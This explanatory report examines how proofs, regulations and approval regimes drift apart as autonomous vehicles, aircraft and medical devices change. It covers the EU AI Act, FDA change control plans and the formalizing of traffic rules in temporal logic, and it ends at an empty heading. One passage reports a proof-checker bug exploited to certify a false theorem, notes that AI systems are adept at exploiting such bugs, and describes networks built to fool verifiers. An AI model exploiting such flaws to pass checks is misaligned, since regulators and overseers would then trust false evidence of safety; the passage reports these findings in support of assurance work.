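# Keeping regulation and formal verification compatible for autonomous systems that change

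## Why rules and proofs drift apart when systems change

Driverless cars, drones, delivery robots and some medical devices act without continuous human direction, and many of them change after a regulator has approved them. The manufacturer updates the software or retrains a component on new data, or the machine keeps learning in use. These are adaptive autonomous systems. Regulators write requirements for them, mostly in ordinary language. Engineers can also apply formal verification, which means proving mathematically or checking exhaustively that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement under stated assumptions. A proof helps to show that a machine complies with the law only while the proof and the law concern the same machine, in the same surroundings, under the same rule.

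### Statutes, regulations, standards and certification

Statutes are laws passed by a legislature. They usually set broad duties and let an agency fill in the detail through regulations, which are also legally binding but easier to amend. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, use "regulations" more broadly, for "rules, policies and laws set out by some acknowledged authority" to ensure safe design and operation. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

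A technical standard is a document, usually written by an expert panel, that gives guidance on how to show compliance. ISO 26262, for example, is a twelve-part standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Standards have no legal force of their own, but a regulation can give them some by referring to them. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations. In practice, these terms are used less strictly. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, for instance, are regulations, and American car makers certify their own vehicles against them.

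Fisher and colleagues point out that certification is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A certifier may rely on test results, engineering argument or a proof. A proof first requires a formal specification, which is a requirement written in a mathematical language that a tool can check. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into such specifications.

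### What a proof establishes

The basic claim of formal verification fits on one line:

M, E ⊨ S

Formal verification tries to prove that a model M satisfies a specification S in an environment E. M may be a program or an abstract description of a whole car. E consists of the environment assumptions, the statements about the surroundings that the proof depends on. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, states the claim in almost the same form, but with P, for "property", instead of S. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verifier as a procedure that takes M, E and S as inputs and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the specification.

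Take a car that turns into a side road where people cross on foot.

- M: the car approaches at no more than 5 metres per second (18 km/h), detects anyone on the crossing from 8 metres away, starts to brake half a second later, and waits until the crossing is clear.
- E: the road surface lets the car decelerate at 5 m/s² or more, and nobody steps onto the crossing once the car is within 8 metres of it.
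- S: the car is never on the crossing while a person is.

A car with speed v, reaction delay t and deceleration a stops within a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

which here comes to 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 metres. Lower speeds and better grip only shorten it, so 5 metres is the worst case that M and E permit. That is less than 8, and the claim holds. It holds for every permitted speed and every permitted surface, which no programme of test drives could cover, since there are infinitely many combinations.

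The proof is correct, but nothing in it shows that the real car behaves like M. Somebody measured the half-second figure or took it from a data sheet. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, state that provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system. Even a tiny mismatch between the two can matter. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neural networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the computer that runs them, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. Because they built the networks for this purpose, the result shows that the gap exists but not how often it would cause trouble by accident.

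E may also not match the real street, where people do step out in front of cars. Wing notes that whoever verifies a system has to assume that E and the property are correct, and may end up changing either one in the process. Seshia and colleagues doubt that engineers can even define all the variables needed to model the environment of a car in rush-hour city traffic.

Regulators have the most reason to worry about the difference between S and the law. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) call the difference between the functions people intend a system to have and those they manage to specify the "semantic gap". In the example, S protects people who are on the crossing. Whether traffic law protects only those people is a legal question that computation cannot settle.

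### The main methods

Model checking represents a system as a finite set of states with transitions between them, and a tool searches those states for a violation of the specification. For the car, a state might combine its position, its speed and whether anyone is on the crossing. If the tool finds a forbidden state that the car can reach, it prints the path to it.

Theorem proving establishes the claim by logical deduction, so it can cover infinitely many cases at once. The braking argument above is a very small theorem. In serious use, a person or a program writes out the steps, and software called a proof assistant checks them. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes one such assistant, in which a small trusted kernel does the final checking and other people can export the proofs and check them independently.

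Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to meet its specification. Engineers assign probabilities to the transitions in a model of the system, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sensor misses a pedestrian, and a tool calculates the overall probability from these. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use the tool PRISM for this kind of risk analysis in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*.

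In runtime monitoring, a component checks the working machine's behaviour, or the assumptions behind a proof, and can trigger a safe response. A monitor in the example car could estimate the road's grip and slow the car whenever there was too little to achieve 5 m/s². Monitoring can reveal that a proof no longer applies, but it proves nothing about future drives.

### Four sources of drift

A correct proof remains correct over time, but it can stop applying to the machine on the road or to the legal requirement. Burton and McDermid list, among the uncertainties of safety assurance, whether an argument stays valid as the system, its environment and society's expectations change. Changes in the verification tools can also stop the proof from applying.

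**The system can change.** If an update lengthens the example car's reaction delay from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds, its stopping distance rises to 8.5 metres, and it can reach the crossing while somebody is on it. The old proof is still correct, but only for the earlier software, which no car runs any more.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in US cities, reported an update with an unforeseen effect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Its cars had long had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on while its stop arm was still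 out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November. The filing contains no formal proof, but it shows that a change to one component can make a car break a traffic rule through another component that had not caused this problem before. An engineer who had re-verified only the prediction component might well have missed the problem.

Machines that learn in use raise the same difficulty, but they have no release date to prompt a new check. Learning changes the knowledge about the system and its environment that the verifier assumed, and *Assured Autonomy* (2020) concludes that verification at design time alone is unlikely to be enough. According to Seshia and colleagues, engineers can either build the learner's future changes into the original verification or repeat the verification incrementally as the system changes.

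**The surroundings** can change even when the software doesn't. On packed snow, the example car might decelerate at only 2 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 8.75 metres. Roadworks can have a similar effect when a crew closes an ordinary lane overnight. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software might let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. In the terms used above, it left M alone and narrowed E. The conditions in which a regulator or manufacturer allows a system to operate are its operational design domain, and shrinking that domain is often the quickest way to make an assumption true again.

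Since 29 January 2022, *The Highway Code*, Britain's official guide for road users, has included the rule that traffic should give way to people crossing or waiting to cross at a junction. Before that, according to RAC's *New Highway Code rules*, drivers had to give way to pedestrians who had already started to cross. The example car satisfies the old wording, but it can break the new rule by driving past a person waiting at the kerb, even though its proof still holds.

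S is easy to rewrite to cover people who are waiting, but the car then has to tell who on the pavement means to cross and who is just standing there, and M does not represent that difference. The rule is also a "should" and not a "must", though Despatch's *changes to the highway code* (2022) explains that a court can use a failure to follow such rules as evidence of liability. A specification with only "satisfied" and "violated" has no obvious way to express that legal weight. *Changes to The Highway Code*, a government bulletin, said the new rule would also change how examiners assess human drivers in driving tests.

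Regulators also loosen rules. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. The UN forum that maintains it raised the maximum speed on motorways from 60 to 130 km/h (IRU, *New automated driving speed limit paves the way for heavy-duty vehicles*, 2022), and the amendment took effect on 4 January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). A proof for speeds up to 60 km/h still applies to a car that stays below 60. A manufacturer that wants to use the new limit needs a new, harder proof, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and is about 4.7 times as long at 130 km/h as at 60.

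**The tools.** On 25 July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof (Openwall, 2026). It exploited a bug that, according to Lean's release notes, let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem (Lean, 2026). The developers released a fix on 28 July. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel flaw, showed that one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda.

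A proof about a car's brakes that passed through the faulty kernel without exploiting the bug is still correct. But a regulator who has on file only that Lean accepted the proof now has weaker evidence than before, and good reason to ask for a second run on the repaired version. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, considers AI systems very good at exploiting such bugs and commented, "This is going to keep happening." Tools closer to vehicles have had faults as well. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted known counterexamples in test problems for neural-network verifiers and found real bugs in three well-established ones: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

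### The call for co-evolution

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu, 2022) proposes dynamic certification, in which a regulator approves a system for particular uses in particular contexts, then widens or narrows the approval as evidence arrives. The paper observes that formal methods help engineers specify and verify a system but do not guide them in translating values and acceptable risk into a formal model. It says dynamic certification would require "an appropriate coevolution of regulatory and formal frameworks".

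The paper identifies the need but leaves most of the institutional method open. It sets out stages of testing and a worked example with a drone. It does not settle which office should write the formal version of a rule, or what a regulator should do with an existing proof when the rule changes.

Some of the same researchers have since returned to the problem. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, who include Bakirtzis, Carr and Topcu, found that some road rules are ambiguous and depend on unstated assumptions about how capable and rational human drivers are. They describe how to derive specifications systematically from such rules as an open problem. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, published two years after the original proposal, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that dynamic certification depends on regulators being able to recognise and enforce good behaviour,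 and that current standards may be too imprecise for them to do so. They warned that without better methods, dynamic certification could become a "mere regulatory checklist".

Abeywickrama and colleagues built a software plugin that regenerates a system's safety case (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use) whenever a formal specification or verification result changes. The process starts from the formal specification, so an amended law does not affect the safety case until a person rewrites that specification.

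The missing method consists of several tasks in a fairly natural order. Regulators and manufacturers first have to agree which changes a system may make without new approval. Somebody then turns the legal requirement into a formal specification and finds out whether current tools can check it. If they can, the regulator has to decide what would make a proof acceptable as evidence. Once the machine is in use, monitors check it and its assumptions, and the regulator extends or cuts back the approval in stages. Somebody has to decide how much to verify again after each update, and amend the specification whenever the rule is amended. This work requires people with the authority and budget to write formal specifications and maintain them for as long as the machines are in service.

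## Deciding which changes a system may make without new approval

Suppose the manufacturer of the example car wants to retrain its pedestrian detector every month. The regulator could forbid this, examine each new version, approve a defined range of versions in advance, or even let the car retrain itself on the road. This choice determines whether a proof has to cover one version, a series of versions, the whole range, or the learning process itself.

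### Four arrangements

A frozen system keeps the same software and learned parameters throughout its service. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes neural networks that engineers train during development and then freeze by fixing their weights, the numbers that determine their output. Freezing suits formal verification because the system in service is the same version that was verified. But it also preserves faults. Waymo could not have corrected its school-bus error in frozen cars, and a British car frozen in 2021 would still follow the old rule on pedestrians at junctions.

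With separately approved updates, the regulator or an independent assessor examines each new version before release. Engineers can verify each version on its own, and an outside reviewer may catch errors they missed. But the review delays each release. The US Federal Aviation Administration discusses this trade-off in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Data from aircraft in service can reveal deficiencies quickly, but having to assure every revision limits how often a company can release updates. A manufacturer that expects a long review may also hold small corrections for one big release, which is harder to check.

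A predetermined change is one the manufacturer describes and an assessor reviews at the first approval, so it needs no new approval later. This gives the regulator more work at the start but lets the manufacturer release updates quickly afterwards. The manufacturer has to know in advance what it will want to change, and describe it precisely enough for someone to tell later whether an update fits the description. Monthly retraining on the same kind of data is easy to foresee, but a switch to a new type of sensor may not be.

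A machine that learns in use adjusts its own parameters as it works. A delivery robot could learn the slopes and kerbs of its district, which no engineer had time to program. But nobody has examined the version running today, and if 3,000 robots learn separately, there may be 3,000 versions. The FAA concludes that qualifying each version is impossible, so safety assurance has to address the learning itself. It also warns that a system may perform worse after learning something inaccurate or something that does not generalise.

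A single machine can combine these arrangements. The car's manufacturer might freeze the braking controller, declare the detector's retraining in advance, and seek separate approval before the car drives on snow.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's strictest requirements, before they go on the market. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, examines what happens when such a system changes afterwards. One of its examples is AI medical devices. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own sector laws.

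The definition in Article 3(23) has this structure:

substantial modification = not foreseen AND (compliance affected OR purpose changed)

"Not foreseen" means that the provider, usually the manufacturer, did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. "Compliance" means compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. "Purpose" means the intended purpose for which the system passed its assessment. If a change meets the definition, the law treats the result as a new system, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment.

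Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. EU law therefore does not ban learning in use, although CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

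Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, is slightly stricter than the definition in Article 3(23). It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Under the definition, the change has to actually affect compliance. A recital guides interpretation but is not binding, so the definition should prevail. Still, a provider often cannot know whether a change affects compliance until it has done much of the reassessment.

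The concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. Under the Commission's guide to that law, known as the Blue Guide, manufacturers can reuse test results and documents for the new assessment if they cover aspects that the modification doesn't affect. Manufacturers can also treat software updates as maintenance if compliance is unaffected. CERRE condenses the Blue Guide's test into a rule of thumb that a modification is substantial if it requires extra safeguards because the product has become riskier, poses a new danger, or no longer fits the risks that the manufacturer first assessed.

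The party that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's legal duties. A hospital that retrained a diagnostic system it had bought could become a provider without intending to.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed scheme for predetermined changes. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For changes outside the plan, the manufacturer must apply the ordinary test of whether a change needs FDA review.

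The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and whether they will reach every device or only some;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against stated acceptance criteria and release the update;
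- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

Suppose a program finds tumours in scans from two types of scanner, and its maker plans to add a third. The description names the new type of scanner. The protocol sets the number and source of the test scans and the lowest acceptable detection rate. The impact assessment covers, among other things, whether retraining on the new scans could make the program worse on the old ones. If the retrained program's detection rate is below the minimum, the plan does not permit the maker to release it.

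The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance also allows for updates that a device makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals, so a plan can in principle cover some learning while the device is in use.

### Software updates to vehicles

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, documenting and delivering updates, and certifies it for up to three years. Before each release, the manufacturer assesses whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the authority's approval of its design. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority whether the approval needs extending or replacing. An identification number links the software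 in a car to the corresponding approval.

Under the UN rule, a manufacturer can release an update without new approval if it doesn't change the approved characteristics, even if nobody planned the update when the authority first approved the car. The authority relies on the manufacturer to identify correctly which updates need approval, and it checks the procedure for doing this more than the individual decisions. Under an FDA plan, by contrast, the agency reviews the specific changes beforehand.

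American car makers certify their own vehicles, so no federal office approves their updates in advance. Waymo did not need such approval for the software release that led to its school-bus recall.

### Aviation regulators and learning in operation

Aviation regulators are more cautious. The FAA distinguishes between "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, and "learning AI", which continues to change. A company may train a new version of a learned system on recorded flight data, but each version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. The agency treats learning systems as a research topic and suggests that they may require new regulations, for instance on active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

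The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar approach in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The guidance applies only to models "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning, in which a model continues to learn while in use. Even for frozen models, EASA said it would at first accept those trained on labelled examples only outside the most safety-critical functions, and those trained on unlabelled data only in even less critical functions.

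In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a proposed third issue of the paper. It adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Reinforcement learning need not continue in operation, because engineers can train a model in a simulator and freeze it before it flies. The agency's announcement does not list learning in operation among the additions.

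EASA (2026) warned in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and listed change management among the evidence that authorities should consider. Under the two agencies' published positions, a company that wants an aircraft to learn in flight has no established route to approval. Their guidance provides a much clearer route for frozen systems, though every retrained version needs new assurance.

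### Proving the requirement for every permitted version

None of these regulators requires a mathematical proof that a permitted change is safe. A manufacturer could still supply one, and for a predetermined change the claim is simple to write down. Let C be the set of permitted versions. The manufacturer has to prove that

for every M in C: M, E ⊨ S

where E is again the set of environment assumptions and S the specification. A proof about the submitted version alone covers just one member of C. For a frozen system that is enough, because C has only one member.

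The example car approaches the crossing at up to 5 m/s, can decelerate at 5 m/s² or more and has to stop within 8 metres. The submitted version has a reaction delay of half a second. The manufacturer expects later detectors to be more accurate but slower, so it asks for permission to use any delay t up to 1 second:

C = all versions with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.0 that are otherwise identical

At the highest permitted speed and on the worst permitted surface, the stopping distance in metres is

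d = 5t + 2.5

This distance increases with t, so the slowest version in C is the worst case. It stops within 7.5 metres, which is less than 8, so this one calculation shows that all of the infinitely many versions in C satisfy the specification.

If the manufacturer later releases an update with a delay of 0.8 seconds, it doesn't have to repeat the braking proof. It only has to show that the new version belongs to C, by measuring or bounding the delay and confirming that nothing else relevant has changed. An update with a delay of 1.2 seconds falls outside C, and the car could no longer stop in time. But leaving C only means that the existing proof no longer covers the car, which may still be safe. With a delay of 1.05 seconds, for example, the car is outside C but would stop safely within 7.75 metres.

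The three parts of an FDA plan match this structure fairly well. The description of modifications defines C, the modification protocol is the procedure for checking that a new version belongs to C, and the impact assessment is the argument that everything in C is acceptably safe. The main difference is the strength of that argument, because an impact assessment can rest on tests and clinical judgement, while a proof has to cover every member of C.

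Learning in use needs an additional step, because no engineer checks whether the latest version still belongs to C. Let M₀ be the version at approval and U the learning rule, which takes a version M and some new data x and produces the next version. The manufacturer has to prove two things:

- M₀ is in C;
- if M is in C, then U(M, x) is in C for every x the machine could encounter.

By induction, the machine never leaves C, however long it learns. Suppose the car keeps its delay of 0.5 seconds but learns how fast to approach each crossing. At 6.5 m/s it would stop within about 7.5 metres, so the manufacturer can define C as all versions with an approach speed of 6.5 m/s or less. A few lines of code then reduce any higher learned speed to 6.5 m/s. The proof depends on those lines and not on what the car has learned, so it is possible to verify a learner whose behaviour nobody can predict in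 detail.

A neural network has no single parameter that engineers can bound so easily. They could define C by the weights, for example by letting each one move up to 1 per cent from its approved value. A program can quickly check that the weights are within these limits, but proving that the network meets its specification for every allowed combination is much harder. The FAA points out that engineers cannot trace the thousands of weights in a large network to higher-level requirements as they can conventional design decisions.

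Alternatively, engineers could define C by behaviour, as all versions whose detector recognises anyone on the crossing from 8 metres away. The braking proof then covers every member of C, but most of the difficulty moves from the proof to the check for membership, because somebody has to show that each retrained detector recognises everyone from that distance.

### How the boundary fails

A vague description leaves C undefined. If a plan permits "improvements to perception", the manufacturer and the regulator can reasonably disagree about almost any update, and a mathematician has nothing to prove. The law is also vague. Drawing on their experience of running or advising businesses, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) write in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the definition of substantial modification remains vague and leaves organisations uncertain.

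CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with software that ranks job applicants. An employer might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy across demographic groups. The employer might also lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes the risk without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose AI model with a newer one. Whether such changes are substantial depends largely on what was anticipated in the first assessment. The same questions would arise for a delivery robot with adjustable safety settings or a language model inside it.

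Because so much depends on the first assessment, providers have an incentive to declare as many changes as possible. CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice. Requiring a manufacturer to prove its claim for every member of C discourages padding, because a broader declaration then needs a harder proof. That deterrent is missing if the manufacturer only has to mention a change for it to count as foreseen.

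Many small changes can also add up. Suppose a regulator classes an update as minor if it lengthens the example car's delay by no more than 0.1 seconds compared with the previous version. Each such update can add half a metre to the stopping distance. After seven updates of that size, the delay has grown from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds and the car can no longer stop in time, even though each update was minor. The set C avoids this because its limit is fixed at approval. A regulator can get the same protection by comparing each update with the last fully assessed version rather than with the previous one.

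Two permitted changes can conflict even when each is safe alone. The car is safe with a delay of 1 second at 5 m/s, and with an approach speed of 6.5 m/s at a delay of 0.5 seconds. With both changes it needs about 10.7 metres to stop. Two separate proofs, each holding the other parameter at its original value, would miss this. The manufacturer has to define C by the combinations it permits, for example by requiring that

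vt + v²/10 < 8

The conflict is harder to spot when the systems come from different companies. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another, from a different vendor, uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. A change control plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores calibrated differently from those it was validated on, and may perform worse even though its own software is the same. In the notation used here, the update has changed M for the first system and E for the second, and a proof about the first system does not cover the effect on the second.

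Performance thresholds create a different problem, because they usually apply to an average, which can hide failures on a small group. Suppose a plan allows any retrained detector that finds at least 99.8 per cent of the people in 100,000 test images, each showing one person, 100 of whom are in wheelchairs. The old version missed 150 people of all kinds, a score of 99.85 per cent. The new one misses all 100 wheelchair users and nobody else, so it passes with a higher score of 99.9 per cent, even though the car can no longer detect wheelchair users. A separate threshold for wheelchair users would have caught this, but somebody would have had to think of including it in the plan.

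A test may miss a rare hazard. A situation that arises at one crossing in a million has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 crossings. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once in a million crossings, a manufacturer needs about three million representative crossings without a failure. Few manufacturers could repeat that many crossings for a monthly update. A proof can cover the rare case even if it never occurs in testing, provided that the model and the environment assumptions include it.

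Regulators sometimes fall back on a proxy that is easier to measure. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission's guidelines presume that a company takes on a provider's duties if it modifies a model using at least a third of the computing power used in the original training. Endal and colleagues object that a modification that takes little computing power can substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks, and that companies further down the supply chain may struggle to estimate the figure. The guidelines treat the threshold as indicative only. A proxy of this kind would be a poor boundary for a physical machine such as the example car, because raising a speed limit in its settings file takes almost no computing power.

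### The case for a narrow or a generous boundary

CERRE recommends that routine changes generally not be treated as substantial modifications, and that the EU's AI Office publish criteria and worked examples of changes that do and do not qualify. It argues that frequent updates are a normal part of building and maintaining AI, and that companies might put off improvements if every update risked a new assessment. The argument is strongest for corrections, since a car with a known braking fault keeps that fault while its repair waits for approval.

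The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in fewer assessments. The author alone is responsible for the conclusions. His cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate how a strict rule could deter improvements but don't measure how often it would.

The main argument for a narrow boundary is that developers are bad at predicting the effects of their own changes. Waymo knew its software better than any regulator could, yet its release made cars pass stopped school buses. A faulty update can also reach thousands of machines at once, whereas a mechanic's mistake usually affects one. A narrow boundary gives outsiders more opportunities to examine changes. But an assessor can miss an interaction between components, as the developer did, so a review might not have caught Waymo's error.

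CERRE accepts that a permissive approach could undermine the rules. It suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it notes that this would add to companies' compliance burden. Such a check would address gradual drift, but it would come too late for an update that was dangerous from the start.

A regulator can allow more freedom for some kinds of change than for others. It can allow a lot where the manufacturer has proved that every version in C meets the specification and can reliably check that a new version belongs to C, as with the limit on the car's reaction delay. It has reason to allow much less for a retrained detector, where the only evidence may be an average score on a test set. Urgent repairs may justify a faster route, with the full assessment done afterward, because although review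 protects the public from bad updates, it also leaves them exposed to the existing fault for longer.

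## Turning a legal requirement into a formal specification

A proof about a machine needs a specification S, no matter how many versions of the machine a regulator permits, and the law seldom supplies one. German traffic law, for instance, requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance from the vehicle in front. Before a tool can check whether a car complies, somebody has to replace "sufficient" with a quantity that a computer can calculate, and two competent people may choose very different quantities.

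### From a duty to a formula

§ 4(1) of the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), Germany's road traffic regulation, generally requires a driver to stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, translates this distance rule and eight others for German motorways into logic.

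The first step is to isolate the duty. § 4(1) also restricts braking by the driver in front, so the researchers gave that duty a separate formula. If one formula covered both, a tool could report a violation without showing which duty the car had broken. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) recommends splitting each duty into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes the required behaviour.

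Maierhofer and colleagues then restated the duty precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it before anyone expressed it in logic. In their version, the car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, so that it hits none of them even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the car has a fixed time to restore the distance. The statute doesn't mention cutting in, so the researchers had to decide what its words "as a rule" allow.

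Each term then needs a definition in measurable quantities. Another vehicle is "ahead" if its rear bumper is in front of the car's front bumper. It "cuts in" if it straddles two lanes, one of them the car's, and is heading into the car's lane. The safe distance is

d = vt + v²/2b − V²/2B

where v is the car's speed, V the speed of the vehicle ahead, t the car's reaction time, and b and B the hardest braking of the car and of the vehicle ahead. This is the stopping distance of the car minus that of the vehicle in front. Maierhofer and colleagues set t to 0.3 seconds, b to 10 m/s² and B to 10.5 m/s². With both vehicles at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is then only 11 metres. Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 1 second, and that change alone would raise it to 32 metres. Neither figure appears in the statute.

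Court rulings fill some of the gaps in Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO). The StVO allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle, and Esterle and colleagues found a ruling that set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. They found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for those too. The StVO also doesn't define overtaking. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing and returning, but German courts count passing alone as overtaking, which brings many more manoeuvres under the rule.

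Aviation law has similar gaps. Under the international Rules of the Air, two aircraft that approach each other head-on, or nearly so, must both turn right if they are in danger of colliding. The turn is easy to specify, but an engineer has to choose an angle for "nearly" and a time or distance at which danger begins.

Esterle and colleagues then add the negation of each exception to the formula's premise. For example, the ban on overtaking on the right applies only if the car is not in an acceleration lane, a lane that leaves the main carriageway, dense traffic, or any other excepted situation. Omitting an exception makes the formula stricter than the law, which may prevent the car from performing a lawful manoeuvre.

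Priorities are harder to specify, because legal texts often leave them out. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe two rules from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a metre of space when they pass a parked vehicle, and the other forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a badly parked vehicle leaves too little room beside such a line, a car that drives past has to break one of the rules. A specification that requires the car to get past while always obeying both rules is impossible to satisfy, so every design would fail verification. Engineers can rank the rules so that the car breaks the less important one, but somebody has to decide the ranking, and intuition is a poor guide to the law. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even to save a life.

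The next choice is the logic, and most researchers use a temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers and found that 90 stated the required properties in temporal logic and another 21 in a probabilistic version. The simplest common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), can express the order of events but not how long they last. *TR2MTL* (2024), which describes a translation tool for traffic rules, therefore uses metric temporal logic (MTL), which can attach a time interval to each of these expressions. Software can sometimes convert a finished rule into another logic. *SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking driving decisions proposed by a language model, uses such tools to rewrite MTL rules in a version of LTL.

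In MTL, with names shortened and the time limit of 3 seconds written in, the distance rule of Maierhofer and colleagues is

G( same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⇒ safe_distance )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right". O[0, 3 s] means "at some point in the last 3 seconds", and P means "one time step ago". The inner bracket is true only when a cut-in begins, because the other vehicle must be cutting in now but not one step earlier. The whole formula means that, at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the car's lane and did not start to cut in during the last 3 seconds, the car is at a safe distance from it.

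### Testing and reviewing the formula

Even a formula this short can be wrong, and it is easiest to check on cases whose answers lawyers and engineers have already agreed on. At 108 km/h, a car steadily following another vehicle at 20 metres should pass under the 11-metre figure, and one following at 5 metres should fail. If a vehicle cut in two seconds ago and left a gap of 5 metres, the car should pass, but if the gap is still 5 metres after four seconds, it should fail.

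Unusual cases are more useful. Suppose a lorry takes five seconds to change lanes. The three seconds start when it first crosses the line, so they run out while it is still moving across. The formula then counts the car as too close, although its driver might reasonably have waited for the lorry to finish. A lawyer has to decide whether that breaks § 4(1). If it doesn't, the engineer has to make the three seconds start later.

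A test set must also include situations in which the rule's premise is true. The formula "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, so a misspelt or badly defined premise can produce a rule that no car ever breaks. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a rule with the opposite problem, which human drivers break almost 100 per cent of the time, probably contains a mistake too.

Lawyers were more involved in some of these projects than in others. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's sequel to the motorway study, had legal support from a robotics law centre at the University of Würzburg. Esterle and colleagues did their own legal analysis and wrote that legal experts still needed to verify it. Both lawyers and engineers need to review a formalized rule, because a lawyer may approve the written sentence without noticing that the formula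 differs from it, and an engineer can confirm that the two match without knowing whether they are legally correct.

### A regulation that already contains a formula

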